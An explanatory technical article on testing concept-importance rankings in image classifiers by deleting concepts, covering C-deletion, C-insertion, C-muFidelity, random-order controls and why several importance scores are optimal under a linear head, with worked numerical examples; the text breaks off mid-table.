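# Testing concept importance by deletion: C-deletion and the effect of sparsity penalties on concept rankings

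## What a concept explanation claims and what deletion can test

A concept-based explanation accounts for a neural network's output in terms a person can recognise, such as "fur" or "wheel". Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take a photograph and return a score for each class on a fixed list. The explanation, for one photograph or for a whole class, is a short list of concepts, each with an importance score. C-deletion tests how those scores rank the concepts. The tester removes the concepts from the network's internal activations one at a time, top-ranked first, and records how fast the class score falls.

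Concept explanations grew out of dissatisfaction with heat maps, which colour the pixels that matter most to a classifier's output. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on vision models, Fel (2024) describes heat maps as showing "where" but not "what". If a heat map highlights a dog's head, the viewer still has to guess whether the ears, the coat or the colour mattered. Fel also found that heat maps helped users expose biases in simple cases but gave them little help in complex ones.

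### An activation as a sum of concepts

Methods that find concepts inside a network first split the network in two. The encoder h turns the image x into an activation a, a list of numbers at some internal layer, and the head g turns a into class scores. The whole classifier is therefore f(x) = g(h(x)). This notation follows *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023), which puts the main concept methods into one framework. CRAFT and FACE, two methods discussed below, swap the letters, using g for the encoder and h for the head.

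The cut can go at any layer. A common choice is the penultimate layer, just before the final linear layer, because the head is then a single weighted sum per class.

The next step approximates the activation a as uVᵀ. Each column of V, the concept dictionary, is one concept, represented as a direction in the space of activations. The vector u holds the concept coefficients, which give the strength of each concept in this image.

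Take an invented network whose penultimate layer has four units, and a dictionary of three concepts: fur = (1, 0, 1, 0), muzzle = (0, 1, 1, 0) and grass = (0, 0, 0, 1). A photograph of a St Bernard on a lawn produces the activation a = (2.1, 1.1, 2.9, 4.0). The coefficients that rebuild it with the least squared error are u = (2, 1, 4):

2 × fur + 1 × muzzle + 4 × grass = (2, 1, 3, 4)

That differs from the true activation by 0.1 in each of the first three units. Suppose the head computes the "St Bernard" logit (the class score before softmax turns scores into probabilities) by multiplying the four units by 1, 2, 0.5 and 0.1 and adding the results. Doing the same to each concept direction gives the concept's weight, and multiplying that weight by the concept's coefficient gives its contribution to the logit.

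| Concept | Coefficient | Weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Muzzle | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Grass | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The contributions add up to 5.9, while the real activation gives 6.15. The missing 0.25 comes from the part of the activation that the dictionary did not reconstruct, so it isn't attributed to any concept.

### Extracting concepts and scoring them

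Grass has the largest coefficient in the table but the smallest contribution, so a large coefficient doesn't make a concept important. Concept methods therefore need two steps, which Fel and colleagues show are common to the existing methods. Extraction finds the dictionary and the coefficients, and importance estimation then scores each concept by its effect on the output.

Concept extraction can start from a list that people draw up. In TCAV (Kim et al., 2018), a person collects example images of a concept, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations from those of random images, and uses the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary to represent the concept. Concept bottleneck models build the list into the network, which first predicts the named concepts and then computes the class from them. Both approaches require someone to think of the concept beforehand and usually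 to supply labelled examples of it.

The alternative is to let an algorithm find the directions. CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) is a typical example. It gathers the images that the model assigns to a class, whatever their true label, because a sample of correct classifications alone could hide biases and failures. It then takes crops from these images, runs them through the encoder and factorises the resulting table of activations. For a new image, CRAFT keeps the dictionary fixed and solves for the non-negative coefficients that best rebuild the activation.

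In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues treat three such algorithms as ways to minimise the same reconstruction error under different constraints. K-means clustering assigns each activation a single concept, so it would have to describe the St Bernard as only fur or only grass. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular directions and picks out those along which the activations vary most, so it can miss a dog's head if every picture in the sample contains one. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) lets concepts add together but not cancel each other out. The table gives Fel and colleagues' results for the three methods on the penultimate layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, averaged over ten classes of the ImageNet photograph collection.

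| Extraction method | Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | Sparsity of coefficients (higher means more zeros) | Change between data subsets (lower is steadier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

They settle on NMF as the compromise. An error of 0.57 still means the leftover in a real network is far larger than the 0.1 per unit in the invented example. Another option is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a long list of coefficients, nearly all of which are zero for any one input.

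An explanation can reconstruct an activation well without any information about what the head does with it. In a hypothetical example from Fel and colleagues, "grass" may be needed to describe the activation for a photograph of a St Bernard, even though the network could classify the dog without it. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) reports measured cases like this. It introduced ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and clusters the segments by their activations. Asphalt appears in almost every ImageNet photograph of a police van, so it forms a clear cluster, but its importance score was low, while the lettering on the van was important. For basketball, however, the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

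### Faithfulness and plausibility

Many people would have put the ball first and would have found an explanation that did so convincing. If ACE's scores are right, that explanation would have been wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw the distinction the field now uses between plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that plausibility also does not depend on the model being correct.

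Asking people whether an explanation looks right therefore cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They extend the objection to tests of whether an explanation helps people do a task. For example, a fake explainer for a text classifier could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works.

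Nobody can directly observe a network's "reasoning" and compare it with the explanation, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still counts validation as an open problem, because proxies rest on different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Deletion is one of these proxies. If a concept matters to the output, removing it should change the output.

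Jacovi and Goldberg trace tests of this kind to what they call the linearity assumption, which they do not endorse. It states that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The assumption holds exactly in the invented network above, where deleting fur lowers the logit by 3.0 whether or not the muzzle is still there. It can fail when the head has more layers. Suppose that either the ears or the muzzle is enough for a high score. Deleting only one of them then changes nothing, so a tester who deleted concepts one at a time would conclude that the network used neither.

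They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some input on which the two disagree. A deletion test fits this view reasonably well because its result is a number.

### From deleting pixels to deleting concepts

Deletion tests began with heat maps. An early version flipped binary pixels one at a time, and Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They ranked the regions of an image by the heat map, overwrote them with random values, starting with the highest-ranked, and tracked the class score. Each region was nine by nine pixels, and they overwrote 100 of them, about 16% of the picture. Their summary number is the area above the curve of the falling class score, averaged over 5,040 images per dataset.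 A larger area means a better heat map. They also overwrote regions in random order for comparison, and on one of three datasets, heat maps based on plain gradients did worse than random.

*Analyzing Classifiers*, also from 2015, studies a classifier that first computes local descriptors, which are numerical summaries of small patches. Changing one pixel requires recalculating every descriptor that covers it, often with little effect on the output, so the paper deletes information by replacing descriptors instead of pixels.

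The names "deletion" and "insertion" come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). Deletion removes the most important pixels first and takes the area under the probability curve, where smaller is better. Insertion adds them first to an empty or blurred canvas, and there larger is better. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to remove human judgement from the evaluation. A classifier might recognise a car by the road under it, and a test that compares the heat map with a box drawn around the car would then mark down the correct explanation. They also noticed that removing or adding pixels can create new evidence. For example, the classifier may mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. Concept deletion has another form of this weakness.

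With ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues extended the deletion test to concepts, but they still deleted parts of the image. They assigned each segment of 1,000 validation images to its nearest concept, then removed the segments one concept at a time, most important first. After they removed the top five concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. For comparison, they also plotted the results of removing concepts in random and reverse order.

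CRAFT moved deletion inside the network, removing a concept coefficient and leaving the image unchanged. The 2023 framework of Fel and colleagues gives the procedure its current name and defines it as setting a concept's coefficient to 0 and running the head on what remains. In the St Bernard example, deleting grass changes u from (2, 1, 4) to (2, 1, 0), and the logit drops from 5.9 to 5.5. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses this kind of intervention, erasing concepts between encoder and head to search for minimal sets whose removal changes the predicted class.

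### The right ranking and the right concepts

Moving the deletion inside the network made the test cleaner but also made the result depend on the dictionary. Readers of a C-deletion result therefore have two questions to keep separate.

One question is whether the ranking is right for the given concepts, which C-deletion tests directly. For any dictionary, some order of removal brings the score down fastest, and the test shows how close a ranking comes to that order. Fel and colleagues prove that several ordinary scoring methods find the best order when the concepts live in the penultimate layer and the score is the logit. The proof requires a linear head. It holds whether or not the concepts are meaningful, so even a dictionary of meaningless directions would have an optimal ranking.

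The other question is whether the concepts are the right ones. A bad dictionary can still produce a good deletion curve. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, took images that a ResNet-34 classified with 100% accuracy, replaced each activation with its rebuilt version uVᵀ, and ran the head again. With CRAFT's concepts, accuracy on the class "Train" fell to 40%. For the other 60% of those images, a tester would be deleting concepts from an activation that the network no longer classifies as a train. On "English Springer" the label stayed the same, but the probabilities shifted considerably. Their own method, FACE, adds a term to NMF that penalises such shifts, and it kept accuracy at 100% on every class they show.

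Deletion also doesn't test a concept's name, because zeroing a coefficient has the same effect on the score whatever people call the direction. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe ACE's concepts in one word, on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym.

CRAFT and FACE give different top concepts when they explain the same ResNet-34 on photographs of rabbits. CRAFT's is "head" and FACE's is "fur (body)". Each ranking could be exactly right for its own dictionary of concepts. Bhusal and colleagues prefer their method, FACE, partly because it scores better on concept deletion across ImageNet classes, 0.891 against 0.752 on a version of the measure where higher is better. But the two methods differ in both their concepts and the order they put them in, and the scores don't show how much of the gap comes from each.

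## Running a C-deletion test

A C-deletion test requires a classifier split into an encoder h and a head g, a dictionary V of k concepts, an importance score for each concept, and some images. The tester follows these steps for each image x.

1. Run the encoder to get the activation a = h(x).
2. Keep V fixed and solve for the coefficients u that best rebuild a.
3. Sort the concepts from most to least important.
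4. Run the head on the reconstruction uVᵀ and record the score of the class in question as s₀.
5. Set the top-ranked concept's coefficient to zero, multiply the changed u by Vᵀ, run the head on the result and record s₁.
6. Set the next concept's coefficient to zero as well, record s₂, and carry on until every coefficient is zero. The last score is sₖ.
7. Plot the scores against the number of concepts removed and compute the area.

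In the St Bernard example, with the ranking fur, muzzle, grass, the logit goes from 5.9 to 2.9, then to 0.4, then to 0.

The test needs little compute because most of the model's computation is in the encoder, which runs only once per image. Bhusal and colleagues use 25 concepts per class, so each image requires 26 runs of the head. At the penultimate layer, each of those runs is a single matrix multiplication.

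The importance scores in step 3 can describe one image or a whole class. In Fel and colleagues' framework, the scores come from a single image's coefficients, so each image gets its own deletion order. Bhusal and colleagues score the concepts for the class and delete them in the same order from every image. A class-level order can start with a concept that a given image doesn't contain. Its coefficient is already zero, so deleting it changes nothing and the curve stays flat for that step. A class-level ranking will therefore tend to look worse than an image-level one, even if it describes the class correctly.

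### The two ends of the curve

The curve starts at the head's output for the reconstruction uVᵀ, which differs from the classifier's output for the image. For the St Bernard, the reconstruction scores 5.9 and the image scores 6.15. Starting the curve at 6.15 and then deleting concepts from the reconstruction adds the reconstruction error of 0.25 to fur's contribution, making it look like 3.25 instead of 3.0. The image's score is also worth reporting, but as a separate number.

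The gap disappears if the classifier takes concept scores as its input, as in a concept bottleneck model. There is no activation to rebuild between the scores and the classifier, so the curve can start at the model's real output. Before FACE appeared, *CLIP-QDA* (Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) proposed an evaluation for models of this kind, with a deletion metric for faithfulness to the model and a detection metric for faithfulness to the data.

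At the other end, every coefficient is zero, so a linear head returns only its bias, the constant that it adds to each class score. (Replacing coefficients with a value other than zero moves this endpoint.) The bias doesn't depend on the image, so the head predicts the class with the largest bias for every photograph, and images of that class still count as correct. This hardly matters with a thousand classes, but with four equally common classes it leaves accuracy at 25%. Bhusal and colleagues found their lowest deletion scores on a four-class dataset and attributed this to simpler decisions, though the endpoint may also have contributed.

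All orders of deletion share both ends of the curve. The ranking only affects the points in between.

### Computing the area

Fel and colleagues define the C-deletion score as the area under the curve and give no formula. The usual way to compute such an area is the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines:

area = (s₀/2 + s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ₋₁ + sₖ/2) / k

Dividing by k makes the horizontal axis run from 0 to 1, so the area is an average score over the whole deletion. To summarise many images, the tester can average the areas, or average the curves and then compute the area. Both methods give the same result if every image has the same number of concepts.

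Testers often stop before deleting every concept when the dictionary is large. The area under the curve then leaves out the late points, where the score is lowest, so it isn't comparable with the area from a full deletion.

For example, suppose three concepts contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a class's logit, and the head has no bias. There is one other class, and its logit stays at 2, although in a real network deleting a concept usually changes the other classes' logits too. If the first class has logit z, softmax gives it a probability of 1/(1 + e^(2−z)).

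Deleting the largest contribution first takes the logit from 6 to 3, 1 and 0. The probabilities are 0.982, 0.731, 0.269 and 0.119, and the area is

(0.491 + 0.731 + 0.269 + 0.060) / 3 = 0.517

Three concepts can be deleted in six orders. The table gives the area for each order, using the probability, the logit and accuracy in turn as the recorded score. Accuracy is 1 when the class scores higher than its rival, 0.5 when they tie at logit 2, and 0 when the class scores lower.

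| Order of deletion (by contribution) | Logit along the curve | Area, probability | Area, logit | Area, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 (best) | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 0.517 | 2.33 | 0.50 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 6, 4, 1, 0 | 0.567 | 2.67 | 0.50 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6, 3, 2, 0 | 0.594 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6, 5, 2, 0 | 0.668 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 6, 4, 3, 0 | 0.721 | 3.33 | 0.83 |
| 1, 2, 3 (reverse) | 6, 5, 3, 0 | 0.745 | 3.67 | 0.83 |
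| Mean of all orders | | 0.635 | 3.00 | 0.67 |

### Logit, probability or accuracy

The best order ranks at or near the top on all three scores, and the reverse order ranks at or near the bottom, but the ranking of the orders in between depends on the score. The orders 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2 are equally good by logit, but 2, 3, 1 is better by probability. The order 2, 3, 1 ties with the best order on accuracy, because the prediction switches to the rival class at the second deletion in both cases.

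The logit has the advantage that, with a linear head, each deletion lowers it by exactly the concept's contribution, but it ignores the other classes. If a concept adds 1 to the logits of both classes, deleting it lowers the recorded logit by 1 but leaves the predicted class and its margin unchanged. Logits also have no common scale, so an area of 2.33 on one network can't be compared with the same area on another. Within one network, images with large logits dominate the average.

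Probabilities depend on the rival classes as well and always lie between 0 and 1, but they hardly change when the classifier is very confident. If the class in the example has a bias of 4, its logit starts at 10. The probability area is then 0.962 for the best order and 0.978 for the reverse order, a difference of only 0.016, compared with 0.228 before. The ranking still matters as much, since the logit areas still differ by 1.33. A test on images that the network classifies with near certainty may therefore show little difference between a good ranking and a bad one.

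Accuracy is the coarsest of the three for a single image, because it can only change from 1 to 0. Averaged over thousands of images, it becomes a smooth curve showing the share that the head still classifies correctly. The tester has to decide what counts as correct. Bhusal and colleagues compare the prediction with the true label and test only images that the classifier originally labelled correctly. To explain the classifier's mistakes, a tester would have to compare the prediction with the classifier's original one instead.

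The tester should choose the measure before looking at the results, because the choice can change which of two rankings scores better. It may be worth reporting the logit alongside one of the other two measures, since the logit shows the effect of each deletion and the others show whether that effect mattered for the classification.

### Papers report opposite directions

For Fel and colleagues, a low C-deletion score is good: the area lies under the curve, and a good ranking brings the curve down early. Bhusal and colleagues use almost the same name, C-Del, for a score where high is good. They take the area over the accuracy curve, computed as

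C-Del = [(A₀ − A₁) + (A₀ − A₂) + … + (A₀ − Aₖ)] / (k + 1)

where A₀ is the accuracy with all concepts present and Aⱼ the accuracy after j deletions. In the three-concept example this gives 0.50 for the best order and 0.25 for the reverse. The trapezoid area under the same two accuracy curves is 0.50 and 0.83. So a reader who sees "C-deletion 0.50" can't tell how good the ranking is without knowing which formula produced it.

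A reader also can't convert one score into the other by subtracting it from 1. Bhusal and colleagues' formula divides the sum of k drops by k + 1, so even if accuracy fell from 100% to zero at the first deletion, the score would be k/(k + 1), which is 0.75 with three concepts and 0.96 with 25. The formula also measures every drop from A₀, so if the head already misclassifies some of a dictionary's reconstructions before any deletion, that dictionary has less accuracy to lose and a lower maximum score.

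### C-insertion

C-insertion reverses the test. It starts from a coefficient vector of zeros and restores the concepts one at a time, so a high area under the curve is good.

Fel and colleagues write that C-insertion adds concepts "following an increasing order of importance", which would mean adding the least important first. This is a slip. In their proof, each step adds the highest-scoring concept not yet selected, and only this order fits their statement that a higher C-insertion score is better. In the three-concept example, adding the contributions in the order 3, 2, 1 gives an area of 0.745. Following the sentence literally would give the order 1, 2, 3 and an area of 0.517, so the best possible ranking would appear to be the worst.

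Both numbers already appear in the table of deletions. Inserting the most important concepts first passes through the same sets of concepts as deleting the least important first, in reverse order. So if both tests use the same baseline, the C-insertion area of a ranking equals the C-deletion area of the reversed ranking, whatever the head. Code for one test can therefore be used to compute the other by reversing the ranking.

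The two scores still carry different information when concepts interact. Take again a head for which either ears or a muzzle is enough, so that its score is 1 if at least one of them is present and 0 otherwise. A third concept, grass, has no effect. The ranking ears, muzzle, grass is as good as any. Deletion gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and an area of 0.50, because the muzzle keeps the score at 1 after the ears are removed. Insertion gives 0, 1, 1, 1 and an area of 0.83. If the head instead needs both ears and muzzle, the same ranking gets a deletion area of 0.17 and an insertion area of 0.50. Deletion looks much better in the second case and insertion much worse, although the ranking is correct in both. Reporting both scores helps separate a poor ranking from a head with redundant concepts.

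### C-μFidelity

With 25 concepts, a deletion curve tests only 26 of about 33.6 million possible subsets. C-μFidelity, the third measure that Fel and colleagues adapt from work on heat maps, instead removes random sets of concepts and tests whether the importance scores predict the size of the effect.

The tester picks a set size m and draws many sets S of m concepts. For each set there are two numbers to record:

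- the sum of the importance scores of the concepts in S
- the drop in the class score when the coefficients of all concepts in S are zero, measured from the score for the full reconstruction

C-μFidelity is the Pearson correlation between these two lists, so its maximum is 1.

If the tester deletes one concept at a time in the three-concept example and uses the contributions as importance scores, the logit drops are 3, 2 and 1. These equal the scores, so the correlation is 1. If the tester records probabilities instead, the drops are 0.251, 0.101 and 0.029. With the same scores, the correlation is 0.98, because softmax makes the relation between scores and drops nonlinear.

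Unlike C-deletion, C-μFidelity depends on the sizes of the importance scores as well as their order. Suppose an explanation method gives the three concepts scores of 100, 2 and 1. Every C-deletion and C-insertion result stays the same because the order hasn't changed, but C-μFidelity, measured on the logit, falls from 1 to 0.87. C-μFidelity is therefore useful when readers will look at the scores themselves, for example in a bar chart that shows one concept as fifty times as important as another. If the explanation is just an ordered list, C-deletion is closer to what readers will use.

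### Why the test needs a random order

In the example, the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.119 under every order of deletion. If all contributions are positive, the curve falls at every step even when the ranking is worthless. A falling curve therefore shows that the concepts carry information about the class, but not that the ranking is right. To evaluate the ranking, the tester has to compare it with orders chosen without regard to importance.

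With three concepts, the tester can try all six orders. Their mean area is 0.635, compared with 0.517 for the best order. But three of the six orders beat the mean, and a random order has a one-in-six chance of being the best, so the spread of the random results matters too. With 25 concepts there are too many orders to try, so the tester has to sample them.

If the head is linear and the score is the logit, the tester can calculate the mean area for random orders without running them. Each concept has a j/k chance of being among the first j deletions in a random order, so the average logit falls in a straight line from s₀ to sₖ. The mean area is therefore halfway between the two, which in the example is (6 + 0)/2 = 3. If the score is a probability or an accuracy, the tester has to run the random orders.

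Samek et al. and Ghorbani et al. ran this random-order control. Fel et al. compared eight scoring methods with one another but described no such control, so their comparison can show which method is best but not whether it is much better than chance.

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that predict from hospital records whether a patient in intensive care will die. A sparse autoencoder supplied a dictionary of 1,280 concepts, such as falling kidney function, and a second network selected and ranked 64 of them for each prediction. For 500 intensive-care stays, Yeo and colleagues set the selected concepts to zero in ranked order and measured how much the predicted probability of death changed. As a control, they repeated the deletion in random order and averaged the results over ten trials.

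After 26 deletions, the ranked order had shifted the prediction by 0.170 and the random order by 0.099. Since random deletion achieved 58% of the shift, the ranking can't be credited with all of it. The two curves meet once all 64 concepts are deleted, so the random orders shuffled the same 64 concepts. This makes the control demanding, because even the random deletions removed concepts that the second network had scored as relevant.

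Two details make the figures harder to interpret. Yeo and colleagues chose 26 deletions because the gap is widest there, so an area over all 64 deletions would be a fairer summary. They also measure the shift from the full network's prediction instead of the reconstruction's, so both curves include some reconstruction error before the first deletion. However, the gap persisted when they applied the same dictionary to later patients from the same hospital.

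*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a random control, but a weaker one. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the name of each class. The paper's method, EZPC, scores the photograph and the class name on 4,751 concept phrases, then multiplies the two scores for each phrase. Each product is that concept's contribution, and the contributions add up to a class score. Ozdemir and colleagues removed the largest contributions and recorded how far the class score fell and what share of predictions changed.

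| Top concepts removed | Mean drop in class score | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.082 | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.126 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 0.226 | 16.9% |

The class score is a sum of contributions, so removing ten of them lowers it by their total. The drop in the first column of results would therefore grow steadily for any dictionary whose top contributions are positive, which makes it weak evidence for Ozdemir and colleagues' claim that the concepts cause the prediction. The figures do show that the ranking is flat. The first concept contributes 0.031 on average, and the sixth to tenth still contribute about 0.020 each.

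The changed predictions are better evidence. Removing the top ten concepts changed 845 of 5,000 predictions (16.9%), while removing ten random concepts as a control changed 70 (1.4%). Ozdemir and colleagues made this comparison only for ten concepts, so it shows that the top ten matter more than others but doesn't test the order within them.

The size of the gap also depends on which concepts the random ten are drawn from. In the median image, only 190 concepts contribute more than 0.01 to the class score. If the random ten came from the full list of 4,751, as the description suggests, most draws would contain none of these, and almost any ranking that favored concepts with some effect would beat them. Drawing the random ten from those 190 would be a much harder test, and closer to the one Yeo and colleagues ran.

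Ozdemir and colleagues delete concepts from EZPC's class score, which is a surrogate for CLIP, so the test shows which concepts EZPC relies on. They conclude that CLIP itself uses these concepts to decide. EZPC and CLIP predict the same class for 92.9% of images on this dataset, but the conclusion also requires assuming that they reach those shared predictions in the same way.

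## Choosing the score that ranks the concepts

A deletion test needs a ranking of concepts, which many formulas can produce. Most of these formulas were developed to draw heat maps. In their 2023 framework, Fel and colleagues adapted them by replacing pixels with concept coefficients, so a formula for how the class score responds to a pixel becomes a formula for how it responds to a coefficient uᵢ.

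The table defines six of these scores. In it, g is the head's output for one class, and the gradient ∂g/∂uᵢ is the rate at which that output changes as uᵢ grows. The list m contains random numbers between 0 and 1, each of which multiplies one concept's coefficient.

| Score | Definition for concept i | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | ∂g/∂uᵢ | Effect of slightly more of the concept |
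| Gradient times input | uᵢ × ∂g/∂uᵢ | The same effect, scaled by how much of the concept is present |
| Integrated gradients | uᵢ × the average of ∂g/∂uᵢ on the straight path from zero to u | As above, with the gradient averaged while all concepts grow from nothing to full strength |
| Occlusion | g with every concept − g with uᵢ = 0 | Drop in the score when this concept alone goes |
| RISE | Average of g over random m with mᵢ = 1 | Score when this concept stays whole and the others weaken at random |
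| Total Sobol index | E[Var(g given all of m except mᵢ)] / Var(g) | Share of the score's variation that involves this concept |

TCAV is based on saliency, and ACE uses TCAV's importance score. The work on heat maps that introduced RISE also named the deletion test.

The Sobol index takes the most steps to compute. For concept i, the calculation fixes the random multipliers of all the other concepts, varies only concept i's, and takes the variance of the class score. It repeats this for many settings of the other multipliers, averages the variances, and divides by the variance of the score when every multiplier varies. The index comes from sensitivity analysis, a branch of statistics used to find which inputs drive a model's output. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applied it to heat maps because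 deleting one region at a time misses joint effects. The paper distinguishes a first-order index, which measures a region's effect by itself, from the total index, which also includes its interactions with other regions. In one of the paper's heat maps, the tips of a lynx's ears mattered only when an eye was visible too. CRAFT applies the total index to concepts.

### The scores when the head is linear

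At the penultimate layer, the head multiplies the activation by the class's weights W and adds a bias b. With the activation written as uVᵀ, the logit is

g = uVᵀW + b = b + u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + uₖwₖ

where wᵢ = VᵢᵀW is the weight of concept i and uᵢwᵢ is its contribution. Each score then reduces to a short expression.

- The gradient with respect to uᵢ is wᵢ, whatever the image. Saliency is therefore wᵢ, and gradient times input is uᵢwᵢ.
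- Integrated gradients averages a gradient that never changes, so it also gives uᵢwᵢ.
- In occlusion, every term cancels except the deleted one, which leaves uᵢwᵢ.
- In RISE, the other multipliers average ½. The score is b + ½(u₁w₁ + … + uₖwₖ) + ½uᵢwᵢ. Only the last term differs between concepts, so RISE puts them in the same order as their contributions.
- In the Sobol index, varying mᵢ from 0 to 1 moves only the term mᵢuᵢwᵢ, whose variance is (uᵢwᵢ)²/12. The index is therefore (uᵢwᵢ)² divided by the sum of all the squared contributions.

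Fel and colleagues give ½uᵢwᵢ for integrated gradients. The ½ doesn't follow from their definition, since the average of a constant is the constant itself. A useful check is that, with a zero baseline, the integrated gradients of all concepts should add up to the difference between the two ends of the deletion curve. With the ½, they would add up to only half of it. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking.

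For the St Bernard photograph, the formulas give these values.

| Score | Fur | Muzzle | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| RISE | 4.45 | 4.20 | 3.15 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |

Only saliency puts the muzzle ahead of the fur. Two related methods in the same framework do no better here. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of u, which gives wᵢ again. VarGrad takes the variance of those gradients, which is zero for every concept, so it cannot rank them.

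### The best possible order

Fel and colleagues prove that, with a linear head and the logit as the recorded score, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all reach the best possible C-deletion and C-insertion scores. In a second theorem, they prove that these four methods also reach a C-μFidelity of 1.

The published proof uses matroids, mathematical structures on which a greedy choice (repeatedly taking the best available item) is always optimal. For deletion, the argument can be given in four steps.

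1. After any number of deletions, the logit is the bias plus the contributions of the concepts that remain.
2. For a given number j of deletions, the lowest logit therefore comes from removing the j largest contributions.
3. The j largest contributions are always among the j + 1 largest. One order, largest first, is therefore the best at every value of j.
4. A curve that is never above any other curve has the smallest area.

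For C-insertion, the same reasoning shows that adding concepts in order of contribution, largest first, gives the highest logit at every step. For C-μFidelity, deleting a set of concepts lowers the logit by the sum of their contributions. Their importance scores add up to the same sum, except that RISE halves it and adds a constant for each concept. All the sets have the same size, so the constants add the same amount to each, and the correlation between the logit drops and the summed scores stays at 1.

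Fel and colleagues also state a general condition: a score is optimal if concept i scores at least as high as concept j whenever i contributes at least as much as j. This condition allows ties, so VarGrad meets it by giving every concept a zero, even though the resulting order is arbitrary. The condition should require a concept that contributes strictly more to score strictly higher.

The theorem shows that RISE is optimal when its scores are exact averages over all masks. In practice, a tester averages over a finite sample, and sampling noise can swap the ranks of two concepts whose contributions are close. Gradient times input has no sampling noise, and at this layer it takes one multiplication per concept.

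A test with a known best answer is useful mainly as a check. If some other order gives a lower logit area than the order by contribution, then the code contains an error, the recorded score isn't the logit, or there is a non-linear step between the concepts and the output. A tester can also use the best area to measure how far a ranking gets from the random-order mean to the optimum.

Ranking concepts by contribution gives the best deletion result for any dictionary, so a good result at this layer is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The test can show that a score ranks concepts badly, but not that the concepts themselves are poorly chosen.

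The guarantee also depends on recording the logit rather than the probability. Suppose fur adds 3 to the logits of both "St Bernard" and a rival breed, the muzzle adds 2 to "St Bernard" alone, and there are no other concepts or biases. Ranking by contribution to the "St Bernard" logit puts fur first, which gives the lower logit area (2.25 against 2.75). But deleting fur lowers both logits equally, so the probability of "St Bernard" stays at 0.88 until the muzzle is deleted too. Deleting the muzzle first lowers it to 0.50. The probability area is therefore 0.79 when fur is deleted first and 0.60 when the muzzle is. With two classes, the best order for probability ranks concepts by their contribution to the difference between the two logits.

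### What goes wrong with saliency

Saliency contains the concept's weight but not its coefficient, so it gives the same value whether or not the concept is in the image. Take a second photograph of the St Bernard, from behind, with coefficients 2 for fur, 0 for muzzle and 4 for grass. The logit is 3.4. Saliency still ranks the muzzle first, and deleting it does nothing:

- by saliency (muzzle, fur, grass): 3.4, 3.4, 0.4, 0, an area of 1.83
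- by contribution (fur, grass, muzzle): 3.4, 0.4, 0, 0, an area of 0.70

A random order would average 1.70 on this photograph, so saliency does slightly worse than chance.

Saliency also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. NMF determines the product of a coefficient and its direction, but not how to divide the size between them. Doubling the fur direction to (2, 0, 2, 0) and halving its coefficient to 1 leaves the activation unchanged. But it doubles the weight of fur to 3.0, so saliency now ranks fur above the muzzle, even though fur's contribution is still 3.0. Anyone who ranks by weights alone, including the weights of a sparse linear model, has to fix the scale of the directions first.

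A concept's TCAV score is the share of a class's images for which the class logit's gradient along the concept is positive. At the penultimate layer of a network with a linear head, that gradient is the same for every image, so the score is either 0 or 1. TCAV can separate the concepts that raise the logit from those that lower it, but it can't rank the concepts within either group.

### What goes wrong with Sobol indices

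The Sobol index is based on variance, so it doesn't show whether a concept raises or lowers the logit. With a linear head, the index is proportional to the squared contribution. If four concepts contribute 3, −4, 2 and 1, and the bias is zero, the concept that lowers the logit by 4 ranks above the one that raises it by 3.

| Order of deletion (by contribution) | Logit along the curve | Area |
|---|---|---|
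| By contribution: 3, 2, 1, −4 | 2, −1, −3, −4, 0 | −1.75 |
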